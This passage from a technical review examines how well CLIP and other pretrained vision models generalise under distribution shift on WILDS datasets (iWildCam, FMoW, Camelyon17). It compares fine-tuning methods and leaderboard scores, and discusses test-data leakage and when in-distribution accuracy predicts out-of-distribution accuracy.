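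where α is between 0 and 1. An α of 0.5 takes the plain average. The result is a single network, so it costs no more to run than either original. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, introduced the method and tested it on a ViT-L/14 that takes images of 336 by 336 pixels. On five ImageNet variants, ordinary fine-tuning lowered average accuracy from 73.4% to 68.6%, and averaging the weights raised it to 76.9%. ImageNet accuracy also improved slightly, from 86.2% to 86.8%.

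With the same α of 0.5, WiSE-FT improved on ordinary fine-tuning by 6.2 points on iWildCam's OOD test and by 3.5 points on FMoW's. Later experiments did not reproduce the iWildCam gain. When Goyal and colleagues used ID validation data to choose α for an ordinarily fine-tuned ViT-B/16, averaging did not change the iWildCam score. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) reports that several fine-tuning methods did better on iWildCam without averaging, and attributes this to CLIP's poor zero-shot performance there. That explanation is plausible but incomplete, because zero-shot CLIP also scored below 30% on both datasets in the original experiments, where averaging helped. Model size and fine-tuning settings may also matter.

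**Model soups** average several fine-tuned models. Developers normally fine-tune many versions with different settings and keep the best one. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) instead ranked the versions by validation accuracy and built a "greedy soup" by adding them to an average one at a time, keeping each only if validation accuracy did not fall. With 72 versions of CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet, the soup scored 50.8% on the five variants, compared with 47.8% for the best single model.

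**FLYP** ("finetune like you pretrain") keeps CLIP's original training task. It turns each label into a caption, such as "a photo of a zebra", and continues to train both the image and the text model to match images with captions. For a batch of images and captions, let s_ij be the similarity between image i and caption j. The loss is

−Σ_i [log(exp(s_ii) / Σ_j exp(s_ij)) + log(exp(s_ii) / Σ_j exp(s_ji))].

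The first term is small when each image is most similar to its own caption, and the second when each caption is most similar to its own image. If a batch contains two images of zebras, the loss pushes the first image away from the second one's caption, even though that caption also fits it. When Goyal and colleagues removed these conflicts on PatchCamelyon, accuracy fell by 1.3%. They think the method works because it matches pretraining exactly, but they regard the reason as an open question.

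Goyal and colleagues compared most of these methods on ViT-B/16. The ImageNet OOD column averages the five variants. For FMoW, the ID column shows accuracy and the OOD column shows accuracy in the worst region.

| Method | ImageNet ID | ImageNet OOD | iWildCam ID | iWildCam OOD | FMoW ID | FMoW OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3 | 58.7 | 8.7 | 11.0 | 20.4 | 18.7 |
| Linear probe | 79.9 | 57.2 | 44.5 | 31.1 | 48.2 | 30.5 |
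| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.4 | 54.8 | 48.1 | 35.0 | 68.5 | 39.2 |
| LP-FT | 81.8 | 60.5 | 49.7 | 34.7 | 68.4 | 40.4 |
| FLYP | 82.6 | 60.2 | 52.2 | 35.6 | 68.6 | 41.3 |

The linear probe beat ordinary fine-tuning by 2.4 points on the ImageNet variants but lost to it by 3.9 points on iWildCam and 8.7 on FMoW. The experiments behind LP-FT give reason to expect this if CLIP's features are good for everyday objects and poorer for camera-trap and satellite images. CLIP's web-trained features were still useful on both WILDS datasets, even though the zero-shot model had failed, because a linear probe on them almost matched the OOD scores of the fully fine-tuned 2021 baselines (31.0 on iWildCam and 32.3 on FMoW).

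The gentler methods, LP-FT and FLYP, also helped less on WILDS, where they beat ordinary fine-tuning by at most about 2 points, compared with more than 5 points on the ImageNet variants. FLYP's 0.6-point advantage in OOD score on iWildCam could be chance, since the confidence interval for its score was ±1.2 points. Goyal and colleagues also started ordinary fine-tuning from a classifier built from the class names instead of a random one, which may have prevented some of the damage that LP-FT is meant to avoid.

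Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) got similar results with a more recent method in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*. They split CLIP's features into a large set of more specific ones, such as "ladder" or "red paint", only a few of which are active in any image. They then fine-tuned CLIP with a penalty for activating features that were inactive in the original model. On ImageNet, ordinary fine-tuning preserved only 19% of these features, while the new method preserved 78%.

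With ViT-B/16, the method scored 38.1 on iWildCam's OOD test set, compared with 35.6 for ordinary fine-tuning, and 42.8% on FMoW's, compared with 40.2%. Fine-tuning with a much simpler penalty on any change in the features also scored 42.8% on FMoW, so tracking specific features was not necessary for that gain. On iWildCam, the simpler penalty scored 34.7, below ordinary fine-tuning.

Methods that did well on the ImageNet variants did not always do well on WILDS. One example from Morelli and colleagues is CaRot, which adds a form of self-training to FLYP's loss. CaRot beat ordinary fine-tuning by more than 4 points on average on four ImageNet variants, but it scored well below ordinary fine-tuning on the OOD tests of iWildCam (29.2) and FMoW (26.8%).

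### The best and newest scores

Researchers could submit scores to the official WILDS leaderboard under common rules. Goyal and colleagues compare FLYP with the leaderboard's top four iWildCam entries in December 2022. The table adds the 2021 baseline and the gap between ID and OOD scores.

| Method | Network | ID | OOD | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 baseline | ResNet-50 | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 |
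| ABSGD, which weights training examples by their loss | ResNet-50 | 47.5 | 33.0 | 14.5 |
| Ordinary training | PNASNet | 52.8 | 38.5 | 14.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | CLIP ViT-L | 55.8 | 41.4 | 14.4 |
| Model soup | CLIP ViT-L | 57.6 | 43.3 | 14.3 |
| FLYP with weight averaging | CLIP ViT-L, 336 pixels | 59.9 | 46.0 | 13.9 |

The OOD score rose by 15 points, almost half of its original value. The gap narrowed by only about 2 points because scores on familiar cameras rose almost as much as scores on new ones. Most of the narrowing had already happened with the second ResNet-50.

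Chi and colleagues report the highest OOD scores. They leave CLIP unchanged and train a small second network beside it to learn what CLIP lacks for the task. For each new domain, the model uses 16 unlabelled images from that domain to adjust its predictions. This is a modest requirement for a camera trap or a hospital, but it gives the model information the 2021 baselines did not have.

The next table compares the 2021 baselines with the best and newest results. OOD gain is the improvement over the 2021 baseline.

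| Dataset and metric | Model | ID | OOD | OOD gain | Remaining gap | Differences from the 2021 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, macro F1 | 2021 baseline | 47.0 | 31.0 | – | 16.0 | – |
| | FLYP, ViT-L at 336 pixels (2022) | 59.9 | 46.0 | 15.0 | 13.9 | None in metric or split |
| | Chi and colleagues, ViT-L/14 (2025) | Not given | 48.6 | 17.6 | Unknown | Uses 16 unlabelled images from each new camera |
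| | Morelli and colleagues, ViT-B/16 (2026) | 49.6 | 38.1 | 7.1 | 11.5 | None in metric or split |
| FMoW, worst-region accuracy | 2021 baseline | 58.3 | 32.3 | – | 26.0 | – |
| | FLYP, ViT-L/14 | Not given | 46.0 | 13.7 | Unknown | None in OOD metric |
| | Chi and colleagues, ViT-L/14 (2025) | Not given | 46.7 | 14.4 | Unknown | Uses 16 unlabelled images from each new domain |
| | Morelli and colleagues, ViT-B/16 (2026) | 69.2 | 42.8 | 10.5 | At most 26.4 | ID score is accuracy over all regions |
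| Camelyon17, accuracy | 2021 baseline | 93.2 | 70.3 | – | 22.9 | – |
| | Chi and colleagues, ViT-L/14 (2025) | Not given | 96.1 | 25.8 | At most 3.9 | Uses 16 unlabelled images from the new hospital |

The newest iWildCam and FMoW scores are lower than some older ones because Morelli and colleagues used the smaller network. Their FMoW gap is an upper limit, since accuracy in the worst region can't exceed overall accuracy. Chi and colleagues give no ID score for Camelyon17, but the gap is at most 3.9 points because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

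Some recent results do not belong in this table. For example, *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) reports accuracy on iWildCam instead of macro F1. It also describes the FMoW test as covering 17 held-out countries, which is not the official split.

All the pretrained models in the table are versions of CLIP, which dates from 2021. Neither Chi and colleagues nor Morelli and colleagues included newer multimodal chat models in their main comparisons, so these scores may understate what the best models of 2026 can do.

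The absolute gains are the main evidence against the claim that pretraining helped little. On Camelyon17, the error rate at the new hospital fell from 29.7% to 3.9%. On FMoW, accuracy in the worst region rose from about a third to nearly half.

### How much of the gain came from web data

The best CLIP models differ from the 2021 baselines in several ways besides pretraining data. They are larger, and their developers used better training methods and sometimes unlabelled images from the test domain. Comparing CLIP with the strongest models trained without web data gives a fairer estimate of how much that data helped.

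For iWildCam, the best such comparison on the leaderboard is PNASNet, a convolutional network that predates CLIP. Its OOD score of 38.5 accounts for half of the improvement from 31.0 to 46.0. It also beat a CLIP ViT-B/16 with ordinary fine-tuning, which scored 35.0, so web pretraining did not make up for a weaker network. The larger CLIP models, however, beat PNASNet by 3 to 8 points.

The size of the improvement also depends on the metric. In the results that Chi and colleagues compiled, FLYP with ViT-L/14 had a macro F1 of 41.9 on new cameras, about 11 points above the 2021 baseline. But it labelled 72.2% of the photographs correctly, compared with 71.6% for the baseline. Most of the gain must have come from species with few photographs. That would help a biologist who studies rare animals, but it would barely change the total number of errors to correct by hand.

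Most of the gain on **Camelyon17** did not depend on web data. Randomly altering the training images raised accuracy to 82.0%, and SwAV reached 91.4% using unlabelled pathology slides. Chi and colleagues also list MABN, a convolutional model that adjusts some of its weights using a few unlabelled images from the new hospital. It scored 92.4%, 3.7 points below the best CLIP result. That gap is about half of MABN's remaining errors, but much smaller than the 25.8-point difference in the table.

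**FMoW** gives the strongest evidence that web data helps. Noisy Student reached 37.8% using unlabelled images from the test years, while ordinary fine-tuning of the smaller CLIP model reached 39.2% without them. FLYP with the larger model reached 46.0%. The training method may explain some of this difference, since *Improving Baselines in the Wild* reports that minor changes to the training settings raised the 2021 baselines by a relatively large margin, mainly on FMoW. Sagawa and colleagues obtained 58.7% with true labels from the test years, which serves as an upper reference. Web pretraining closed about half the gap between their ordinary model and that score.

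On **PovertyMap**, web pretraining did no better than the best convolutional model, MABN. Chi and colleagues' larger CLIP model and MABN both reached a correlation of 0.56 on the lower of the urban and rural scores, up from 0.45 in 2021. The comparison is somewhat unfair to CLIP, which received only three of the eight image channels.

These comparisons all indicate that web data contributed less than the gains over the 2021 baselines suggest, slightly less on FMoW and considerably less on Camelyon17. None of them completely isolates the effect of the pretraining data, because PNASNet and CLIP differ in design, and MABN and FLYP differ in method. Isolating it would require training the same network in the same way on the task, once from web-scale weights and once from ImageNet weights.

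### Test images in the pretraining data

Sagawa and colleagues note that all the WILDS datasets come from public sources. The collections behind iWildCam, FMoW and Camelyon17 appeared between 2018 and 2020, before OpenAI released CLIP. OpenAI did not publish CLIP's training images, so outside researchers can't check whether they included any of the test images. If so, CLIP had already been trained on images from some of the cameras or hospitals that WILDS treats as new.

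Test images in CLIP's pretraining data would matter most if their captions gave the right answer, because the model could then partly memorize the labels. The zero-shot results suggest that this did not happen on a large scale, since a model that had memorized labels should do better than chance on Camelyon17 and better than always answering "empty" on iWildCam.

CLIP could also have been trained on the images without useful captions. It would not have learned the labels, but its features might have adapted to a hospital's stain or a camera's background, and fine-tuning could then use those features. Zero-shot scores would not reveal this. The SwAV experiments indicate how much it could matter, because they deliberately included unlabelled images from the test domain on some datasets. The gain was 9.4 points on Camelyon17 and 1.5 on FMoW. Leakage could therefore do the most harm on Camelyon17,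 although a web crawl for captioned pictures probably collected few small patches of medical scans.

Related images can also leak information. A camera trap takes thousands of photographs of the same background, and a satellite passes over the same town every year. Removing exact copies of the test images from the pretraining data would leave these related images in.

If test data leaked into the pretraining data, it would raise OOD scores and make pretraining look better than it is. It could also shrink the OOD gap by exposing the model to the test domains. The large absolute gains are therefore less certain than they look. The remaining gaps are, if anything, underestimates, so leakage can't explain why a pretrained model still does worse on new cameras.

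Researchers can examine this directly when the pretraining data is public. Goyal and colleagues also fine-tuned a CLIP model trained on LAION, a public collection of web images and captions, but they report its results on ImageNet, not WILDS. Researchers could search LAION for WILDS images, remove them and other pictures from the same places, and pretrain the model again. A check that takes less compute is to test existing models on photographs from cameras that ecologists installed after the pretraining data was collected.

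## When accuracy on familiar data predicts accuracy on new data, and when it does not

On FMoW, in-distribution (ID) accuracy predicts out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy almost perfectly, and ImageNet pretraining does not change the relationship. On iWildCam, pretrained models follow a different trend from models trained from scratch. On Camelyon17, ID and OOD accuracy are barely related. The trend matters for judging pretraining because it shows how much OOD accuracy to expect from better ID accuracy alone.

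### Thousands of models and a straight line

Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models and ran about 100,000 evaluations, many of them on versions saved during training. For each shift, they trained many models on data from the same source, measured each model's accuracy on an ID and an OOD test set, and plotted the two accuracies against each other, with one point per model. The models ranged from modern convolutional networks to random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an image by finding the most similar training images.

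Earlier theory gave little reason to expect a regular pattern. It typically guarantees only that ID and OOD accuracy differ by no more than some measure of the distance between the two distributions. If that distance is 0.3, a model with 90% ID accuracy could have any OOD accuracy from 60% to 100%. But in plots of models' OOD accuracy against their ID accuracy, for many shifts the points fell very close to a single line, below the diagonal where the two accuracies are equal.

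The points fall closest to a straight line when the axes are rescaled. Miller and colleagues use the probit scale, which replaces an accuracy p with Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2, so the scale stretches the region near 100%. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in rescaled OOD scores that the line accounts for, so a perfect fit would have an R² of 1.

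| Training and ID test data | OOD test data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs in ten classes | CIFAR-10.2, a later imitation of the original test set | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| FMoW | Later years | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, models pretrained on ImageNet | New cameras | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 0.536 |
| Camelyon17, models trained from scratch | New hospital | 0.40 |

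Common ways of improving a model moved it along the same line. On FMoW, one line fitted all the models when Miller and colleagues varied network size and training settings, tested a ResNet after each of 70 passes through the data, and cut the training set from 76,863 images to as few as 1,000. More satellite images from the same years therefore raise accuracy in later years, but only as much as the gain in ID accuracy predicts. Miller and colleagues conjecture that on shifts like this one, a line predicts the OOD accuracy of any model with ordinary training to within 1 percentage point.

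### A simple model that produces the line

To explain the pattern, Miller and colleagues analyse an artificial task with two equally common classes, y = −1 and y = 1. Each example x has d features. In the ID data, the examples of class y form a round Gaussian cloud with centre yμ and standard deviation σ in every direction. The shift changes the centre and the spread to

μ′ = αμ + βΔ and σ′ = γσ,

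where Δ is a random direction. The factor α changes the distance between the two classes, γ changes the amount of noise, and β sets how far the centres move in the random direction.

For any linear classifier that does not depend on Δ, the theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ,

|Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) − (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy)| ≤ (β/(γσ)) √(2 log(2/δ) / d).

On the probit scale, all such classifiers therefore lie close to a line with slope α/γ, and the possible deviation from this line shrinks as the number of features grows.

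The proof is short. A linear classifier with weights θ predicts the sign of θ·x, and its ID accuracy is Φ(θ·μ / (‖θ‖σ)). The quantity in brackets is the distance from a class's centre to the decision boundary, in units of the noise. After the shift, it becomes

(α/γ) × (θ·μ / (‖θ‖σ)) + (β/(γσ)) × (θ·Δ / ‖θ‖).

The first term is the old value times the slope. The second depends on the overlap between the classifier's direction and the shift's direction. In a space with many dimensions, two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular, so the overlap is close to zero. The shift therefore multiplies the probit of each classifier's accuracy by about the same factor, even if the classifiers differ greatly in quality.

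Suppose the slope is 0.7. An ID accuracy of 95% has a probit of 1.645, and 0.7 × 1.645 = 1.151. Converting back gives an OOD accuracy of Φ(1.151), or about 87.5%. The same calculation for other ID accuracies gives the following line.

| ID accuracy | Predicted OOD accuracy | OOD gap |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 72.2% | 7.8 points |
| 90% | 81.5% | 8.5 points |
| 95% | 87.5% | 7.5 points |
| 99% | 94.8% | 4.2 points |

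The gap between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution accuracy changes along the line, even though every model on the line has zero effective robustness. Raising ID accuracy from 90% to 99% would halve the gap just by making the model better at the original task.

The more features there are, the more closely models must follow the line. For β = 0.5, γ = 1, σ = 1 and a probability of 95%, the theorem allows a classifier with 100 features and 95% ID accuracy to have between 84.5% and 90.1% OOD accuracy. With 100,000 features, the range narrows to between 87.4% and 87.6%.

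The theorem assumes Gaussian data and linear models, so it does not prove that neural networks tested on photographs must follow a line. Nonlinear methods such as nearest neighbours did follow the predicted line in simulations of the artificial task. For real images, the theory predicts that the line should hold if the shift rescales the existing variation in the data, but can fail if the shift changes the shape of that variation. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding two kinds of noise to CIFAR-10 photographs. R² was 0.93 when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the photographs, and 0.44 when the noise was independent in each pixel.

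### Where pretrained models fall

Networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on FMoW scored higher than networks trained from scratch on both the in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) tests, but the two groups followed the same linear trend between ID and OOD accuracy. This was true for both average and worst-region accuracy. Pretraining therefore raised OOD accuracy without adding effective robustness, which is OOD accuracy beyond what ID accuracy predicts.

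A linear probe on CLIP did not deviate significantly from the FMoW line either, even though web pretraining gave CLIP clear effective robustness on ImageNet variants. Miller and colleagues suggest that CLIP's web images included far fewer objects relevant to satellite images than to everyday photographs. They did not test full fine-tuning of CLIP on FMoW, the method that produced much higher scores in later years. Those scores rose on both ID and OOD data, so they alone don't show that CLIP deviated from the line.

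Results on CIFAR-10.2 suggest that training on the task's own data helps to put pretrained models on the line. ImageNet networks fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 followed the usual line. Miller and colleagues also tested ImageNet networks without fine-tuning, restricting their predictions to classes that match CIFAR-10's. These zero-shot networks lay above the line and closer to the diagonal. They had not trained on either source, so neither test set was more familiar to them. They still scored lower on CIFAR-10.2, so its images must be somewhat harder for current models, although people do about equally well on both sets.

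On **iWildCam**, fine-tuned ImageNet networks again had higher ID and OOD scores than networks trained from scratch, but they followed a different line. Miller and colleagues conjecture that networks learn to recognise objects from many viewpoints because ImageNet's camera angles vary. The 243 training cameras may cover a narrower range of angles, so this ability would help at a new camera. It would help less on FMoW, where every image is taken from directly overhead. The conjecture fits both results, but nobody has isolated the effect of viewpoint, and ImageNet might also help with lighting, backgrounds or animal poses.

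The Gaussian theory allows for such an effect because the line depends on the classifier having no information about the shift's direction Δ, and pretraining data that resembles the new domain can provide it. Miller and colleagues simulated this by adding 50 or 100 examples from a third distribution, whose class centres lay near those of the shifted data. This raised OOD accuracy and lowered ID accuracy. Each amount of extra data produced roughly its own line, much as pretrained and untrained networks do on iWildCam, although real pretraining improved both scores. On this account, the size of the pretraining dataset matters less than whether it covers how the new data differs.

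The iWildCam lines are less certain than the FMoW line. Many species have ten or fewer photographs in the test set, and macro F1 gives each species equal weight, so the confidence intervals are wide. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also affected the trend. Fine-tuned networks trained with it tended to lie above the line for networks trained without it, but the networks with the best ID and OOD scores did not use it.

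The choice of ID test set can also affect the correlation. In an earlier version of iWildCam, the WILDS team randomly divided photographs from the training cameras between training and ID testing. Camera traps take photographs in bursts, so photographs of the same animal taken seconds apart could end up in both sets. On that version, the correlation between ID and OOD scores was much weaker, and the fine-tuned networks had similarly high ID scores but widely varying OOD scores. The current version divides the photographs by date. The experiments on the two versions also differed in image size and a few other settings, but Miller and colleagues are confident that the random division was the main cause of the weaker correlation.

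### The missing line at the new hospital

The points for Camelyon17 are even more scattered. Models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from 50% to 95% at the new hospital. Miller and colleagues tried several changes that might have revealed a trend.

| Training | R² for single runs | R² after averaging ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Pretrained on ImageNet | 0.05 | 0.14 |
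| With random colour changes | 0.77 | 0.95 |

ImageNet pretraining did not restore a linear trend between ID and OOD accuracy, even after averaging. The low R² may partly reflect a narrow range of ID accuracies, since ID accuracy can account for little of the variation in OOD accuracy when the models all have similar ID accuracy. But OOD accuracy was still extremely variable, and a hospital could not have used ID accuracy to pick a good model.

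For this shift, general pretraining on photographs did not make OOD accuracy more predictable. Randomly changing the colours of the training images worked much better. This method takes little compute and targets the known difference between hospitals, and it both strengthened the trend and raised average OOD accuracy. All the resulting models had fairly high ID accuracy, so it is unclear whether weaker models would follow the same line.

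Miller and colleagues also considered whether the test images are too similar to each other. The OOD test has 85,054 patches, but they come from only ten slides at one hospital. If a network handles one slide's colours badly, it may get thousands of patches wrong at once, so the test behaves like a much smaller one.

A test of this idea used the aeroplane and cat images from CIFAR-10. Each test set started with a limited number of images per class, which were altered repeatedly until the set had 10,000 images. The line fitted very poorly with one or two originals per class. The fit was much better with 100 or 500, and R² rose from 0.66 to 0.94. Repetition in the training set weakened the fit less, with an R² of 0.89 even for two originals per class.

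Similar test images probably contribute to the scatter on Camelyon17, but they can't explain it alone. The trend became strong when colours were changed in training, even though the ten test slides stayed the same. More likely, networks differ in how much they rely on colour, and the small number of slides magnifies the effect of those differences.

### Higher ID accuracy with lower OOD accuracy

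A cloud of points can also hide a trade-off. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found one on Camelyon17 by comparing models that shared a starting network. They took ten networks that the WILDS team had trained on the dataset with different random seeds. For each network, they retrained only the final layer for between one and ten passes through the data, with ten new seeds, which gave 1,000 models in total.

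For nearly all the starting networks, models with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy, but the ID differences were small. To cover a wider range of ID accuracy, Teney and colleagues trained sets of 24 final layers together, with a penalty that pushed each layer to rely on different features. The negative relationship then became obvious. For some starting networks, OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy and then fell, which suggests that the models eventually overfitted to the training hospitals.

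The way researchers choose models can hide this pattern. When Teney and colleagues kept only the ordinary models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten starting networks together, the slope disappeared, leaving a vertical band of models with nearly equal ID accuracy but very different OOD accuracy. A large study by Wenzel and colleagues had reported the same vertical pattern and found no trade-off on any dataset. Discarding models with less than the best ID accuracy, as many benchmarks recommend, has a similar effect because it removes the models that would show that a lower ID score can accompany a higher OOD score.

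The original WILDS results also show a sign of this trade-off. Selecting the Camelyon17 model on ID validation data raised its ID accuracy but lowered its OOD accuracy.

Teney and colleagues found inverse correlations between ID and OOD accuracy, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets. The clearest cases included a dataset from Wild-Time, a benchmark of shifts over time, and Waterbirds, an artificial dataset in which the background usually matches the type of bird. Models often reached their best ID accuracy and their best OOD accuracy at different points in training, and the same conflict appeared between training methods.

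These results show that better ID accuracy doesn't always help, but they don't establish how often it hurts, which Teney and colleagues acknowledge is hard to estimate. On Camelyon17, the clearest evidence came from an unusual training method applied only to the final layer. The trade-off is not a fixed limit of the task, because the best methods on the WILDS leaderboard, which add knowledge about the task that ordinary training lacks, exceeded both the highest ID accuracy and the highest OOD accuracy in these experiments.

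#### How a spurious feature causes the trade-off

A spurious feature, such as a hospital's staining colour, correlates with the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Teney and colleagues prove that in a linear regression, using one more spurious feature can lower the in-distribution error and raise the out-of-distribution error, if the feature changes enough between the two data sources.

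In an invented example, the quantity to predict is y = x + e, where x is a stable feature and e is noise with variance 1. A second feature, s, equals y plus its own noise, with variance 0.25 in the ID data and 4 in the OOD data. A model that predicts y from x alone has a mean squared error of 1 on both datasets. The best ID predictor using both features is 0.2x + 0.8s, which has an error of 0.2 on ID data and 2.6 on OOD data. Ordinary training would produce this second model, which would also score better than the first on an ID test.

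More training data from the same hospitals would not change the result, because s is useful there. Citing Fang and colleagues' work on CLIP, Teney and colleagues therefore doubt that scale without careful data selection will prevent inverse correlations.

#### Fitting noisy labels

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes another way that higher accuracy on familiar data can come with lower accuracy on new data. It arises when the training data has both wrong labels and nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task. The relevant features indicate the right label, so a model that trains until it fits every example has to use the nuisance features to memorise the wrong labels. This may do little harm on familiar data, but the nuisance features change when the data comes from a different source, and can then lead the model to wrong predictions.

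Sanyal and colleagues tested whether accuracy on familiar data predicts accuracy on new data, using a modified version of FMoW with five classes. They paired each class with a particular world region in 90% of the training images and added label noise with probability 0.5. They then fine-tuned about 400 networks pretrained on ImageNet, varying the design, width and training settings. The out-of-distribution images came from the original WILDS test set.

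| Training condition | Relationship between ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|
| Noisy labels, all fitted | Inverse |
| Noisy labels, not all fitted | Positive, but weaker than without noise |
| No label noise, all labels fitted | Positive |
| Noisy labels, no link between class and region | Almost none |

In this experiment, the correlation reversed only when the labels were noisy, the networks fit the training data completely, and class was linked to region. Every network started from ImageNet weights, so pretraining did not prevent the reversal. Early stopping, stronger regularisation and narrower networks each prevented it. The noise level was extreme, so the experiment mainly shows that the correlation can reverse on a real satellite task. On the original FMoW dataset, the correlation is strongly positive.

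Smaller amounts of label noise are common. For example, some iWildCam labels apply to a whole burst of photographs, so an empty frame may be labeled with an animal that appeared just before or after it. Miller and colleagues removed many of these frames from their evaluation, which raised R² by one or two percentage points. They left the training labels unchanged, so their result does not measure how much fitting wrong labels affected the trend.

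Sanyal and colleagues also prove a bound for linear classifiers. Let k be the number of nuisance features that a classifier uses, with weights between τ and M in size. Let γ measure how strongly the average shift pushes those features against the classifier's prediction, C be the largest score that the classifier gives any example, and σ be the spread of the shift. These symbols are separate from those in the earlier theorem. If C is small enough compared with kτγ, the probability that the shift flips a positive prediction is at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

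Γ = k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²).

For example, with τ = M = σ = 1, γ = 0.5 and C = 5, a classifier that uses 20 nuisance features has at least a 46% chance of a flipped prediction. With 100 nuisance features, the chance is over 99.9%. A shift that changes each nuisance feature only a little can therefore do great damage to a classifier that uses many of them.

The two theorems are compatible because they assume different shifts. Miller and colleagues assume a shift in a random direction, which in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to any classifier's weights. Sanyal and colleagues assume a shift that opposes the weights on nuisance features. In their simulation, they built the shift from each trained classifier's weights. With 20% of the labels flipped, larger training sets raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy. The positive correlation between the two accuracies returned as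 they turned the shift closer to perpendicular to the weights.

Whether accuracy on new data rises linearly with accuracy on familiar data may therefore depend on how the shift relates to what models have learned. Satellite images from a different year may differ in many details without systematically contradicting the cues a model uses, whereas a new tissue stain can directly contradict a colour cue that a tumour classifier uses. Pretraining would help with the new stain if it made the classifier rely less on colour, but pretraining on photographs apparently did not do this consistently.

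### Checking for a line without labels

Plotting ID accuracy against OOD accuracy requires labelled OOD data, which a hospital or ecologist may not have. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found a substitute that works with unlabelled images. They measured agreement, the share of images on which two networks make the same prediction. They plotted ID agreement against OOD agreement for many pairs of networks and compared this plot with the one for accuracy.

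| Dataset | R² for accuracy | R² for agreement |
|---|---|---|
| FMoW | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| iWildCam | 0.738 | 0.424 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.263 | 0.226 |

Agreement between networks followed a line in the same cases where accuracy did, and the two lines nearly coincided. A developer can therefore collect unlabelled images from a new site, run several networks on them and check whether agreement is linear before relying on in-distribution accuracy. The relationship has been observed but not proved. The match between the two lines also seems specific to neural networks, since it failed for methods such as random forests.

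On FMoW, the agreement line had a slope of 0.954 and an intercept of −0.121 on the probit scale. A network with 60% ID accuracy has a probit of 0.253, so the line gives 0.954 × 0.253 − 0.121 = 0.121, or an estimated OOD accuracy of 54.8%. The true accuracy line gives 53.1%. A refined version of this method had an average error of 1.3 percentage points on FMoW and about 5 points on both Camelyon17 and iWildCam. Several competing methods did worse on Camelyon17, but an average error of about 5 points could easily hide the difference between two candidate models.

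Baek and colleagues treat iWildCam as a dataset without a linear trend, whereas Miller and colleagues say it has one. The disagreement is partly about terms. Baek and colleagues call a correlation strong only if R² is at least 0.95 and weak if it is at most 0.75, so even the R² of 0.881 that Miller and colleagues found for pretrained networks would not count as strong.

The analyses also differ in how they group models and measure performance. Baek and colleagues plotted pretrained networks together with networks trained from scratch because, they said, both followed the same trend, but Miller and colleagues had found two separate lines on iWildCam. Fitting one line to two groups with different trends would tend to lower R². Baek and colleagues also define their measure as accuracy, while Miller and colleagues used macro F1. Together, these differences probably explain most of the disagreement.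 Both sets of results support the conclusion that iWildCam is less predictable than FMoW.

*Data Curation Matters* (2025) extends the analysis to models trained on tabular data and plots macro F1 alongside accuracy, because shifts often come with class imbalance that accuracy may not reflect. In that case, a linear relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data could be a poor guide to which model to use.

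### Selecting and judging models without a line

If ID and OOD accuracy follow a strong linear trend, the model with the best ID accuracy should also be the best, or close to it, on the new data, so a developer can choose a model without OOD labels. Only the ranking of the models matters for this choice, so a curved trend would work just as well. *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) uses Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings, to measure the correlation between ID accuracy and accuracy on eight OOD datasets for 3,000 network designs. It gives separate values for different kinds of image corruption, which is useful because an average could hide a kind of shift on which ID accuracy ranks the designs badly.

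When in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy don't follow a linear trend, the model with the best ID accuracy may be among the worst at a new hospital. Teney and colleagues therefore advise developers to track performance on several distributions. WILDS supports this by providing a separate validation hospital for Camelyon17, but accuracy at one new hospital may not predict accuracy at another. When Miller and colleagues stopped training at the point of best accuracy on the validation hospital, R² between ID accuracy and accuracy at the test hospital was only 0.46. Stopping at the best ID accuracy raised it to 0.77. This made test accuracy more predictable but not necessarily higher, since the WILDS team's own model had lower OOD accuracy when selected that way.

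Effective robustness measures how far a model's accuracy on new data exceeds the accuracy predicted from familiar data. It also becomes unreliable when that prediction is poor. On Camelyon17, a pretrained model could score 20 points above a fitted line and still be well within the range of models without pretraining, so the 20 points would not show that pretraining had helped.

On iWildCam, the baseline for effective robustness is imprecise. By definition, it is the line fitted to models without extra pretraining, and that line has an R² of only 0.54. A study could instead compare CLIP with the better-fitting line for networks pretrained on ImageNet, but that would answer a different question, whether web data adds robustness beyond what ImageNet provides. Studies that use different baselines can therefore report different effective robustness for the same model.

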